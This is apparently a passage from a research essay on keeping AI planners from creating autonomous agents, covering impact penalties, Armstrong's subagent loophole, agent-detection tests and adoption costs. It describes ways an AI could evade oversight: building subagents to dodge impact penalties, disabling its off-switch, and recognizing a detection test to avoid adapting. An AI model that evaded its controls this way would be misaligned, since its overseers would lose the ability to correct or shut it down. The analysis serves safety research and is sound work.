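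The designers supply a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which need not include the goal they should have written. For each one, Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the reward the system could expect if it took action *a* in situation *s* and from then on did its best to maximize Rᵢ. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

and the system maximizes

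R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*).

R is the main reward, λ is again a weight, and Scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(*s*, ∅). Suppose two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the robot does nothing, and breaking a machine lowers one of them to 4. The penalty is 6 and the scale is 20, so the robot loses 0.3λ.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. If it counted only losses, a robot that expected people to shut it down could hide from them without penalty, because staying active only increases what it can do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) calls the list of Q-values an "attainable-utility profile" and adds that counting both gains and losses helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities.

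Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions. The full version achieved the best outcome in all five, including leaving an off-switch alone and not pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. An ordinary system failed three of the five. In further tests, as few as five random functions prevented side effects, which supports the idea that many goals depend on the same abilities. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method also scales to complex environments.

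One of the failures matters for building agents, because an agent's effects mostly come after it is built. A simpler version of AUP, which looked only one step ahead, disabled its off-switch. People would shut it down unless it disabled the switch within two steps. If it did nothing on the first step, it could still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it on the first changed its measured ability to stay active by only 1. The difference would have been 250 if the comparison had been with a system that people had actually shut down. The full version avoids this failure by comparing what happens after several steps of doing nothing.

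### When the subagent's power is not counted

AUP would probably penalize building an agent that obeys the system, since commanding it would make many goals easier to achieve. In 2020 Armstrong argued that the system can avoid the penalty by building an agent that it does not command.

Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) illustrates a penalty on gaining power with two buttons on a grid. A robot is rewarded the first time any robot reaches the blue button. The red button serves only to measure power. The robot starts eight moves from it, so its ability to get the red button pressed has a value of γ⁸, where γ is a discount factor below 1. The robot is penalized if this value rises. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so with a heavy penalty the robot takes a detour of 28 moves.

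A second robot could take the short route to the blue button in nine moves. Even when the second robot is next to the red button, the first robot is still eight moves away and cannot tell it to go there, so the first robot's measured ability stays at γ⁸. If γ is 0.95, the detour is worth about 0.24, while a plan that spends five turns building the second robot and nine getting it to the blue button is worth about 0.49.

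The first robot also has to build the second without triggering the penalty. In Armstrong's solution, the first robot programs the second before switching it on. If the first robot ever tries to reach the red button, the second must help or hinder it just enough to keep the first robot's chances of reaching it the same. The penalty stays at zero because it depends on what would happen if the first robot tried. The first robot never tries, so the second is free to pursue the blue button.

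How far a robot can avoid the penalty by building a second robot depends on the baseline, the situation with which the penalty compares the present. Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the second robot exists, the first can do nothing forever and never incur another penalty, whatever the second does. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong concludes that a subagent, such as the second robot, completely undermines every impact measure with this baseline.

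Designers could instead compare the present with a world in which the system had never acted. Building a subagent then makes no difference to measures that do not refer to the original system's own abilities. AUP refers to those abilities, so the second robot in the button example still avoids the penalty, although it has to respect some limits. This baseline also encourages strange behaviour. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that gets a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had never acted.

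Penalties for losing power are harder to avoid. In another of Armstrong's examples, the first robot has to give its own legs to the second. If the second is independent, the first can no longer reach the red button and is penalized for the loss. It can avoid the penalty by building a robot that obeys it, but obedience would count as a gain in power in the earlier example. A penalty for both gains and losses therefore requires a careful compromise. Armstrong compares it to keeping little cash in your pocket while carrying a bank card, so that you could withdraw more.

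Armstrong concludes that the trick does not really require subagents. Any system whose penalty depends on its own future options can lower the penalty by restricting them. A robot that could stop itself from turning while it walks could pass beside the red button without becoming more able to press it.

Plan D avoids the AUP penalty even more easily. Its program works for the shop, and starting it doesn't let the planner do anything it couldn't do before, so a penalty based on the planner's abilities would be close to zero. Measuring the program's abilities instead would require first identifying the program as an agent and deciding what it "could" do. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a boulder that rolls past the red button. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn, and a program with fixed instructions may be just as unable to act differently.

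### Replies to the subagent objection

In the comments under *Appendix*, an earlier post in which Armstrong made the argument, Turner called the problem he had found the main open challenge in measuring impact. But Turner thought a design choice was at fault, and that it should be possible to define a system's own power cleanly. He also noted that the example gives the first robot extra abilities, including being able to put any program into the second robot.

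Another reader, Flo, questioned why the second robot would be so free. Flo argued that if the second robot might have to weaken the first to keep the penalty low, building it should itself incur a large penalty, unless the weakening is reversible. In reply to Flo's earlier summary, Armstrong said that the second robot has the same goal as the first, including the penalty, but the penalty still depends only on the first robot's abilities. The second can therefore become very powerful while making small adjustments to the first. Whether a real system could make such precise adjustments for many auxiliary goals at once is an open question. Armstrong has shown how this can be done in simple grids and expects a sufficiently intelligent system to manage it elsewhere.

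One commenter proposed adding an auxiliary reward for reaching any state other than the one just before the subagent exists. Building the subagent would then change the measured abilities. Armstrong, commenting on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replied that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which he suspects is impossible. He added that the penalty for building one has to exceed the penalties the system would otherwise incur. The system may accept a single large penalty at the start if the subagent keeps later penalties at zero.

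Turner later suggested using the main goal itself as the only auxiliary goal and penalizing only gains, so that a system could not become much better at its main goal without changing the measure. Armstrong answered that the penalty would still vanish whenever the system did nothing, and that a subagent could briefly hold the system back so that finishing the subagent on time looked no better than pausing. Turner largely agreed that the underlying problem is a system's freedom to restrict its own future actions, but he expected a better design to solve it.

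### Giving no credit through a chosen path

AUP discourages a system from changing its own abilities, whatever the reason. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) has a narrower aim. Its method lets a system affect a sensitive part of the world but removes any reward the system would get by doing so.

They call such a part "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm deliberately. A user's political beliefs are an example. The designers draw a diagram of what affects what and find every path that runs from the system's action through the delicate part to its reward. They then score each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action:

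score(*a*) = expected reward if the system does *a*, with Z as it would be under the default,

where Z is the delicate part.

In the first example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person and earns 10. Z is the person's position, and its default is on the path, so the robot gets no credit for pushing them and takes the long way. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the robot takes the short way.

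Plan D affects the shop's sales through the program's choices. The designers would make those choices the delicate part and might take "carry on as before" as the default plan. Under that default, nobody writes the program, so it makes no choices and sends no orders. Plan D's score then includes the cost of a programmer but none of the sales her program would bring in, so Plan C scores much higher.

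This is the dependence penalty with λ = 1 and with whatever would have happened under the default plan as the replacement. It handles existing agents better than replacing every autonomous component with fixed behaviour. If the supplier already has an agent that sets prices, the default includes those prices and the planner can take advantage of them, but the planner gets no credit for changing how that agent behaves.

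Removing the incentive does not guarantee safety. Farquhar and colleagues also require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that accidental effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. They tested their method on a simulated recommendation system whose users become more interested in whatever it shows them. The method reduced the change in users' preferences with little effect on accuracy, but the preferences still changed, and even random recommendations caused some change.

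The same could happen in the shop, because a planner that gets no credit for an agent's work gains nothing by either proposing or avoiding one. It might recommend a contractor for his low fee, and the contractor might build an agent. With λ slightly above 1, the dependence penalty would at least lower that plan's score, provided someone foresaw and marked the agent.

Farquhar and colleagues also say that it is hard to divide the real world into the parts the diagram needs, and that deciding which parts are delicate is an ethical choice. They add that experiments alone cannot measure the effect along one path beyond a single step, although a good enough simulation can calculate it. For Plan D, the designers could at least estimate sales without the program fairly well, because the shop runs without it now.

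### Forbidding agents or removing the reason to build them

In a comment on Armstrong's 2016 post, AlexMennen suspected that preventing a superintelligence from creating subagents would be much harder than designing controls that it has no incentive to evade by creating subagents. Armstrong suspected so too, but thought prevention was still worth some work.

The four plans show why AlexMennen might be right. If a rule forbids agents but the planner still scores plans by their results, an agent remains worth 40,000 more than Plan C. The search will find whatever earns that money without meeting the rule's definition of an agent. Armstrong likewise wrote that an imperfect definition invites a subagent that just avoids it. If an agent earned the planner nothing extra, the planner would gain nothing by exploiting gaps in the definition.

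The dependence penalty and path-specific objectives only partly achieve this, because they remove credit only for components that someone has marked. The search still favours an unmarked agent. A ban has the same weakness. Christiano's approval-directed agents and MONA don't need components to be marked, because they give no direct credit for any later results.

Armstrong's post also mentions letting subagents exist while limiting their influence or their independence. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) develops a version of this for systems that people must be able to shut down. The system has five objectives: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. Nayebi weights them so that the task never outweighs the safety objectives. The low-impact objective is a form of AUP for systems that cannot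 observe everything around them.

A separate requirement is that subagents must also respect shutdown commands, which avoids relying on AUP to detect them. Nayebi claims to bound the probability of a safety violation, even for systems that create other agents and have learned the objectives imperfectly. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent that someone has tampered with will ever violate the requirements, although checks over a limited period are feasible. Plan D could be acceptable under such a scheme if its program stopped whenever the manager told it to.

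## Testing what a plan builds for goal-directedness

A penalty on autonomous components works only if someone can tell which components are autonomous. Another proposal makes that judgment the main safeguard. People examine each artifact after building it but before using it, and reject any that behaves as an agent. This test suits Plan D better than a review on paper, because Plan D's program exists by then.

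Testers cannot rely on whether a developer calls a program an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found that the term still has no widely accepted definition and that leading companies use it differently. OpenAI's definition covers systems that independently accomplish tasks for a user, which arguably includes Plan C's ordering program. Anthropic's covers systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools, so it would exclude Plan D's program if the programmer built it another way.

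### Information and importance

Armstrong tried to devise such a test with the robot that faces a hundred doors. The robot succeeds so much more often when it listens to the announcement that an observer can tell from its success rate alone whether it listens. Armstrong wanted to turn this into a scale, with a random choice of door at the bottom and the robot's performance with the AI itself inside and in full control at the top. Obstacles would provide the points in between. For example, a robot with a giant cannon has to find out where a guard is standing before it can shoot him, which takes more information than setting off a neutron bomb but less than persuading him.

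One problem with this scale is that many artifacts make full use of the information they are given without being agents. In a building with a hundred floors, for example, each button press gives the lift log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, as much as the announcement gives the robot, and the lift nearly always reaches the right floor.

Armstrong had tried a different approach in *Detecting agents and subagents* (2015). He proposed taking a slice of the world at one moment and looking for the part most valuable to know about or to change. To make this precise, he imagined an observer whose only aim is to gather resources. It sees everything in the slice but can pass only limited information to an active copy of itself, so it passes on what matters most. That information would almost certainly include a superintelligence that someone has just switched on.

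If importance suddenly jumps from one place to another, an agent may have built a subagent. The method could also show whether the first agent still controls the second, because if it does, changing the first agent's goal would still matter a great deal. An AI might try to hide by making its behaviour depend on a scrambled function of the positions of all the atoms in the solar system, so that every atom becomes important. Armstrong replied that the atoms matter only because the AI is there, so one can compare the world with a version without the AI.

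A commenter said that this defines powerful things rather than agents. Armstrong had already accepted that the method might pick out something other than an agent, because he thought anything it picked out must be important. That reasoning is reasonable for a superintelligence but helps little when the plan is for a shop, where the most important fact about next month may be a leak above the storeroom. The importance of a program that nobody has started also depends on what it will do, which is what the testers are trying to find out.

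### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is a rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A company that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent by this definition, since it will change them if it learns that customers have become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it will not grow to keep the pipe blocked if the pipe gets wider.

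Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and going left gets it with probability 0.30. Experimenters now put the cheese on the right only 10 percent of the time and give the mouse enough trials to notice. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese starts going left. It would also switch if they left the cheese alone and made the ice so bad that it usually slipped.

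Further experiments identify the mouse's goal and show whether it is adapting for a purpose or merely reacting. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. If its choices have no effect at all, it stops responding to where the cheese is.

The same test would distinguish the shop's two programs. In a simulation, testers could swap the deliveries, so that ordering milk brings bread and ordering bread brings milk, and let each program observe the results. When milk runs low, Plan C's program would keep ordering milk, while Plan D's would switch to ordering bread.

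Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the agents in a system and their goals, but the proof relies on strong assumptions. Experimenters must be able to change every relevant relationship, and the agents must learn of each change and respond optimally. Otherwise the procedure can report agents that don't exist or miss real ones. A program that never learns of a change will not adapt to it, just as a rock would not. An agent would also choose not to adapt if it recognized the test and worked out that adapting would keep people from starting it.

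The result also depends on where the testers draw the boundary of the system. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the old thermostat still switches the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer learns. They say that detecting goal-directed behaviour often means including the process that created the system.

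That advice is hard to apply to plans. The planner would have designed Plan C's program differently if suppliers worked differently, so the program and the planner together count as an agent. The same is true of a bracket and the planner that designed it, so a test that included the planner would reject everything. If the testers leave the planner out, Plan D's program may pass because it has stopped learning, even if its training made it very good at pursuing the goal. A language model is an exception, because it can read in its input that milk now brings bread and act on that without any change to its weights.

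*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes a definition that ignores how a machine came about. To apply it, one looks for a way to read the machine's internal states as beliefs about a partly hidden world, and its actions as a solution to a decision problem in that world. Such readings may be too easy to find, since even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its internal state influences the world.

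### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes or no with a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps them predict its behaviour. For a possible goal with utility function U, they consider every level of success that a system could have. At each level they take the policy that achieves exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible. They then find the member of this family that best predicts the system's actual choices, and measure how much better it does than random guessing:

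MEG(π) = max over π* of E[ Σ ( log π*(D | observations) − log(1/|D|) ) ].

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. Here π is the system's policy, π* is a member of the family, and the average E is over the system's actual behavior. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, and |D| is the number of options at each decision. A system that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always takes the uniquely best option scores the maximum, which is the sum of log |D| over its decisions.

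The robot makes one decision with 100 options. If it listens to the announcement, it always opens the right door, and the policy that always succeeds predicts this with probability 1. Its score for the goal of getting the paperclip is therefore

log 1 − log(1/100) = log 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

A robot that opens a random door scores 0, because nothing predicts its choice better than guessing. A robot that opens the right door half the time and a random wrong door the other half scores about 1.6.

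One of the paper's theorems makes it easier to test a program before using it. Suppose today's orders affect next year's stock only through tomorrow's stock. Then the program is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's stock as towards next year's, so testers don't have to simulate a whole year to find evidence of a long-term goal.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure only on a small grid with a cliff along one edge. As they made a policy more random, its score fell towards zero, as it should. The score for the assigned goal also fell when they made the goal easier, from 37.8 with one target square to 18.9 with four, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. This is a problem for the shop, where a real agent will get a low score for keeping the shelves full if the supplier is so reliable that almost any pattern of orders would keep them full.

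The score above which to reject a program is also hard to choose, because scores add up over decisions. Even a very simple program scores 365 × log 2 ≈ 253 nats in a year if it makes one yes-or-no choice a day and always picks the uniquely best option.

### The robot that always opens door 37

Suppose a robot opens door 37 whatever it hears, and the paperclip is equally likely to be behind any door. The robot scores 0 for the goal of getting the paperclip. But it scores 4.6 nats for the goal of opening door 37, because it always takes the single best option for that goal. This is as much as the listening robot scores for the goal of getting the paperclip.

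The table compares four robots. For the last column, testers alter the controls so that the robot always goes one door too far, and let it detect the error.

| Robot | Score for getting the paperclip | Score for opening door 37 | Corrects its steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a door at random | 0 | 0 | No |
| Always steers to door 37 | 0 | 4.6 | No |
| Steers to whichever door it hears named | 4.6 | 0 | No |
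| Steers so as to reach the paperclip | 4.6 | 0 | Yes |

The second robot shows how false alarms arise. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, with a wide enough choice of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum goal-directedness score for its own actions, so they think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. Testers who search through all the goals an artifact might have will reject every deterministic program, including Plan C's.

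MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring only goals about things other than the system's own actions. They mention penalizing complicated goals as an alternative, but "open door 37" is about as simple as a goal can be. Even with this restriction to goals about other things, Plan C's program probably gets a high score for the goal of keeping the shelves full, because on an ordinary day it orders what is running low, just as a program with that goal would.

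Testers who measure too few goals make the opposite mistake. If Plan D's program has come to pursue the supplier's loyalty points but the testers measure only the state of the shelves, the program's score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues warn that finding no evidence of goal-directedness does not necessarily mean there is none.

The causal test handles the table better, because only the last robot corrects its steering. A robot that was really trying to open door 37 would have started steering to door 36. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that applying their measure under such changes might combine the strengths of both methods, but leave this to future work.

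### Measurements on language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. A weak model that does its best is therefore fully goal-directed, while a strong one that does not bother is less so. Their measure is

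GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

If random choices give a 15 cm tower, and a model using its abilities fully would build a 17 cm tower but actually builds a 16.5 cm one, then GD is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

The models worked with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task they had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but the readings were typically off by 10 percent of its height. In another task they knew the heights and had to choose how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third task required them to build those towers as well. Each action had a 20 percent chance of turning into a random one, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared as a distraction. The last task combined all of this.

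The researchers also tested the separate steps, such as estimating the height of a single block. They used the results to simulate how well each model would do on the whole task if it used its abilities fully.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. In an extra experiment, urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its result, but it still performed well below its ability.

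The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that Everitt and colleagues measured something fairly stable. But all the tasks involved blocks, and the models are now old. They could not systematically test models that reason at length, because these models often generated the environment's responses themselves.

A high score would show that a program works hard at the goal in its instructions, but a low score would not rule out that the program is an agent, since an agent can pursue a goal with little effort. The method also measures only the pursuit of that goal, so it would miss any others the program had. A program that held back on the full task but not on the separate steps would seem less goal-directed than it was.

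*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also separates ability from goal-directedness, since a system that keeps failing may simply be unable to do the task. The researchers first tested an agent's abilities and then altered its environment. The agent handled changes that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. A tester could easily mistake such a cue for the agent's real goal. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the model's internal activations.

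### Whether an objective measure is possible

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model might fit it equally well.

They mainly argue that the same behaviour fits many goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Door 37 is an extreme case. They also object that the usual diagrams assume that nothing in the agent's surroundings responds to it. When two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A shop's suppliers and customers also respond to its orders.

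Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's other examples are less damaging. If there is no cheese, every behaviour is equally good, so nobody can tell a random walk from a search. They note that the maximum entropy score is then 0. This is the right result for a test that should not raise an alarm without evidence.

Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment to challenge the idea that goals can be found inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, and that the same goal can take too many forms inside them for a probe to recognize it. The experiment is too small to support these conclusions. The classifiers saw only raw weights, and running each network on a few examples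 from both tasks would probably have distinguished the two groups.

Rajcic and Søgaard seem right that the choice of model affects the score, but testers don't need an objective measure. Testers could agree on a list of goals and a set of simulated changes, then measure how often the resulting test is wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if people state the assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

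The planner's search is a more serious problem for such a test. Suppose the test wrongly clears one agent in a thousand. If the planner tries 10,000 versions of Plan D's program, about ten will pass, and the planner can return the best of those. This can happen even if the planner doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead watching how systems behave in realistic simulations, without trying to attribute goals to them. In a simulated shop, testers might see Plan D's program empty the bank account to fill the shelves, and reject it for that, whether or not it was an agent. But they would learn only how the program behaves in situations someone thought to simulate.

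### A necessary condition and a behavioural scale

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) sort systems into three classes by how they process information. A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory. A Class II system has memory but processes information by fixed rules. A Class III system's earlier activity changes the rules themselves. Kagan and colleagues argue that agency requires Class III processing, though not everything in Class III is an agent.

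If they are right, testers could clear any artifact below Class III. Plan C's program would pass, because it remembers how many orders it has sent but never changes its ordering rule. But a chess computer also follows fixed rules, and it chooses each move for its expected effect on the game. So an artifact probably doesn't need Class III processing to be an agent, in the sense of a system that chooses its actions for their expected effect on a goal.

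The class can also depend on how one describes the program. A program that rewrites its own ordering rule every week could be in Class III because the rule changes, or in Class II if one treats the current rule as part of its memory and the code that rewrites the rule as fixed. Kagan and colleagues illustrate their classes with thermostats, electronic components and examples from the brain. These examples clarify the definitions, but they do not show that the condition would separate agents from other software.

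*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) rates AI systems from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, including social agency and goal formation. Each system gets separate ratings for when it is working and when it is idle. To get a 4 when idle, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test, in which people remove every prompt, schedule and outside event and see whether the system still does anything that comes from its own internal state.

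Of the six systems in the comparison, only a companion program called Airi passed. Presgraves developed Airi, was the only rater, and scored the other five from documentation. The comparison is therefore weak evidence, although others could repeat it using the published criteria.

The Idle-Gap Test would also miss Plan D. The plan's program might run on a timer every morning to check the stock, and would do nothing if someone removed the timer. It would therefore fail the test and look less autonomous than Airi, even though each time it ran, it would choose whatever orders it expected to keep the shelves full.

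### What Rice's theorem rules out

No test for goal-directedness can be perfect. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

No procedure can always tell whether a program behaves as an agent. Suppose one could. For any program P, write a new program that runs P to the end, ignores the result, and then does what Plan D's program does. If P eventually stops, the new program behaves as an agent. If P runs forever, the new program never takes any action, so it does not. Testing the new program would therefore reveal whether P stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

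The theorem assumes unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory, so testers could in principle check every state that a program can reach. In practice this works only for very small programs, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Rice's theorem rules out a test that answers correctly for every program, but a test only needs to be right about the programs it approves. It can reject any program it can't verify, as with proof-carrying code. A test that rejects everything also meets this standard, so a cautious test's usefulness depends on how many programs it can approve.

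For instance, it could clear any program that consists of a short table with one fixed response to each stock level. Such a program cannot adapt its policy when its orders start to have different effects, because the table is its whole policy. Plan C's program adds only its counter, which has just 51 possible values and records nothing about what the orders achieved. The table must be short because a long enough one could give the right response to every possible history and so behave exactly like an agent.

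Larger programs could come with a proof that they are not agents, as they can for a limit on orders, but people would first have to agree on a formal definition of an agent. That reopens the dispute over objectivity, since a program may be an agent by one definition and not by another.

A cautious test has a big advantage over one that is merely accurate most of the time, because if it never passes an agent, the planner can't get one through by trying 10,000 versions of a plan. Plan D's program would fail such a test unless the programmer had written something as simple as Plan C's.

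### Harmless parts

A test that flags every agent it examines can still miss one if it examines the agent's parts separately. Suppose a plan produces four programs. One lists possible orders for the coming week. Another uses records of recent deliveries to predict the sales that would follow from any given order. The third finds the largest number in a list, and the last sends whatever order it receives. None of them alone places orders for their effect on sales. Connected in a loop, they choose the order with the highest predicted sales, and they change that choice when the records show that deliveries have changed. Together they form an agent that does the same job as Plan D's program.

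Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which an actor chooses the action rated most highly by a critic, whose only goal is to predict rewards accurately. Neither part has the goal of getting more reward, but together they steer the world towards it.

Christiano had pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram of an actor-critic system shows only the critic as an agent, which would lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that the system is not trying to influence its reward. The causal procedure identifies both the actor and the critic as agents, with different goals. The incentive to influence the reward appears in a coarser diagram that treats the two as a single agent.

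Two programs that are not agents may form an agent when someone connects them, so testing each one separately for goal-directedness may not be enough. Limits on behaviour carry over better to combined programs. If two programs send at most 50 orders each, together they will send at most 100.

Testers therefore have to examine the assembled system, which requires knowing what people will connect. Twenty cleared programs can form more than a million combinations, and the shop's existing software allows many more. Testing again after each new connection would catch the loop, but office staff connect programs all the time, often just by sharing a spreadsheet.

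The testers also have to decide what counts as part of the system. The shop changes its orders when the effects of those orders change, so by the causal definition the manager, staff and software together are an agent. A test that included the staff would therefore reject every plan. But if the test leaves them out, it can miss an agent that relies on a clerk to copy predictions from one program into the next and send the order that ranks highest.

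## What the limits cost and whether developers would adopt them

A limit on planners protects people only if developers adopt it, and they will want to know how much value they would lose by doing so. The capability cost is the value of the best unrestricted plan minus the value of the plan the planner returns under the limit. For the shop, the plain ban on programs has a capability cost of 46,000, because the best unrestricted plan yields 60,000 and the best plan without a program yields 14,000.

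A developer's planner serves many users, and a limit affects their requests differently. Some requests become impossible. Others get a worse answer, and even a good answer may arrive late because someone has to check it. Over all requests,

capability cost = value of the lost requests + shortfall on the rest + cost of waiting for checks.

The shop's 46,000 is entirely shortfall, because the staff can still stock the shelves by hand. If the manager had asked for a program to resize 100,000 product photographs, the plain ban would have made the request impossible to fulfill. Delay matters little to the shop. If the yields are yearly, Plan C earns 6,000 more a year than the best manual plan, so a week spent checking its program costs about 115. For a firm that trades shares, a week's delay could make a plan worthless.

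The ratings below are rough judgements:

| Proposal | Requests lost | Shortfall on the rest | Delay for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans that people can check | Some, such as designs that nobody can explain | Moderate | High, since a person reads every plan |
| Plain ban on programs | Many, including all requests for software | High where software would help | Low |
| Ban with an exemption for proofs | Fewer, but still any program without a proof | Moderate | High while proofs are hard to write |
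| Lists, theorems and probabilities | Most requests for something new | Low | Low for each answer |
| Staying near human proposals | Few | High where the best plan is unusual | Low |
| Penalties for autonomous components | Few | High where an agent would do most of the work | Moderate, since someone has to mark the components |
| Tests of what a plan builds | Some, such as programs too complex to clear | Moderate | High, since people build first and test afterwards |

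Every proposal except the plain ban can leave the shop with Plan C, at a cost of about 40,000, the amount the agent would have added.

Experiments support only a few of these ratings. Training a model to write readable mathematics made it less accurate than training it only for correct answers. Training with MONA lost only the reward that came from reward hacking, but the test environments were built to contain a hack.

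### The advantage of systems that act

In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern argues that AI systems limited to giving advice will lose to systems that act. The economic part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process gains from speeding up one of its steps. If a person takes up a share *h* of the total time, improving the AI can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, if a human overseer accounts for half of the time per decision, faster software can at most double the speed of decisions.

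As AI planners improve, companies gain more by dropping human review. If an AI takes an hour to write a plan and a person takes an hour to check it, dropping the check makes the process twice as fast. If a new model writes the plan in 36 seconds and the check still takes an hour, dropping the check makes the process about 100 times as fast.

The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the computer but still contributed a great deal by choosing among the moves it suggested. From about 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes as trivial as a misclick.

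Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run will learn more from the same resources. An agent can also decide not to act, so it should do at least as well as a tool, given enough data to learn when to hold back.

This second argument is weaker against most of the proposals than the economic one. Under the plain ban, for example, the planner can still run programs and simulations while it searches. The argument does count against Scientist AI, because its Predictor learns only from a fixed data set. The economic argument applies whenever people have to check or carry out a plan.

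Gwern concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

### A reply about coordination

If agents outcompete tools, restricting everyone to tools requires an agreement that each party would gain by breaking. In *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, Steven Byrnes argues that this is no reason to abandon research on oracles. He assumes for the sake of argument that someone can build a safe and capable oracle. He had low confidence in the argument when he posted it, and in 2022 he added that it contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

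Byrnes argues that every safe design will leave somebody tempted to try a more powerful version, because a system that limits its impact will achieve less than one that does not. People will therefore have to coordinate eventually, and he thinks they may as well do so once they have good oracles, which could already speed up science and help people think clearly.

He also argues that oracles make coordination easier. A rogue employee could turn a well-behaved agent into a dangerous one by deleting the code that makes it ask permission, whereas converting an oracle would probably take more work. And outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying the rule "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities as broad as a person's.)

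An AI that follows Byrnes's rule could still display Plan D on a screen, because the rule restricts what the AI does itself but not what people do after reading its answer. In another reply, he suggests that people who find an oracle too weak for their needs ask it how to build a stronger successor, or even a safe agent. The answer would be an agent-building plan that someone had deliberately requested.

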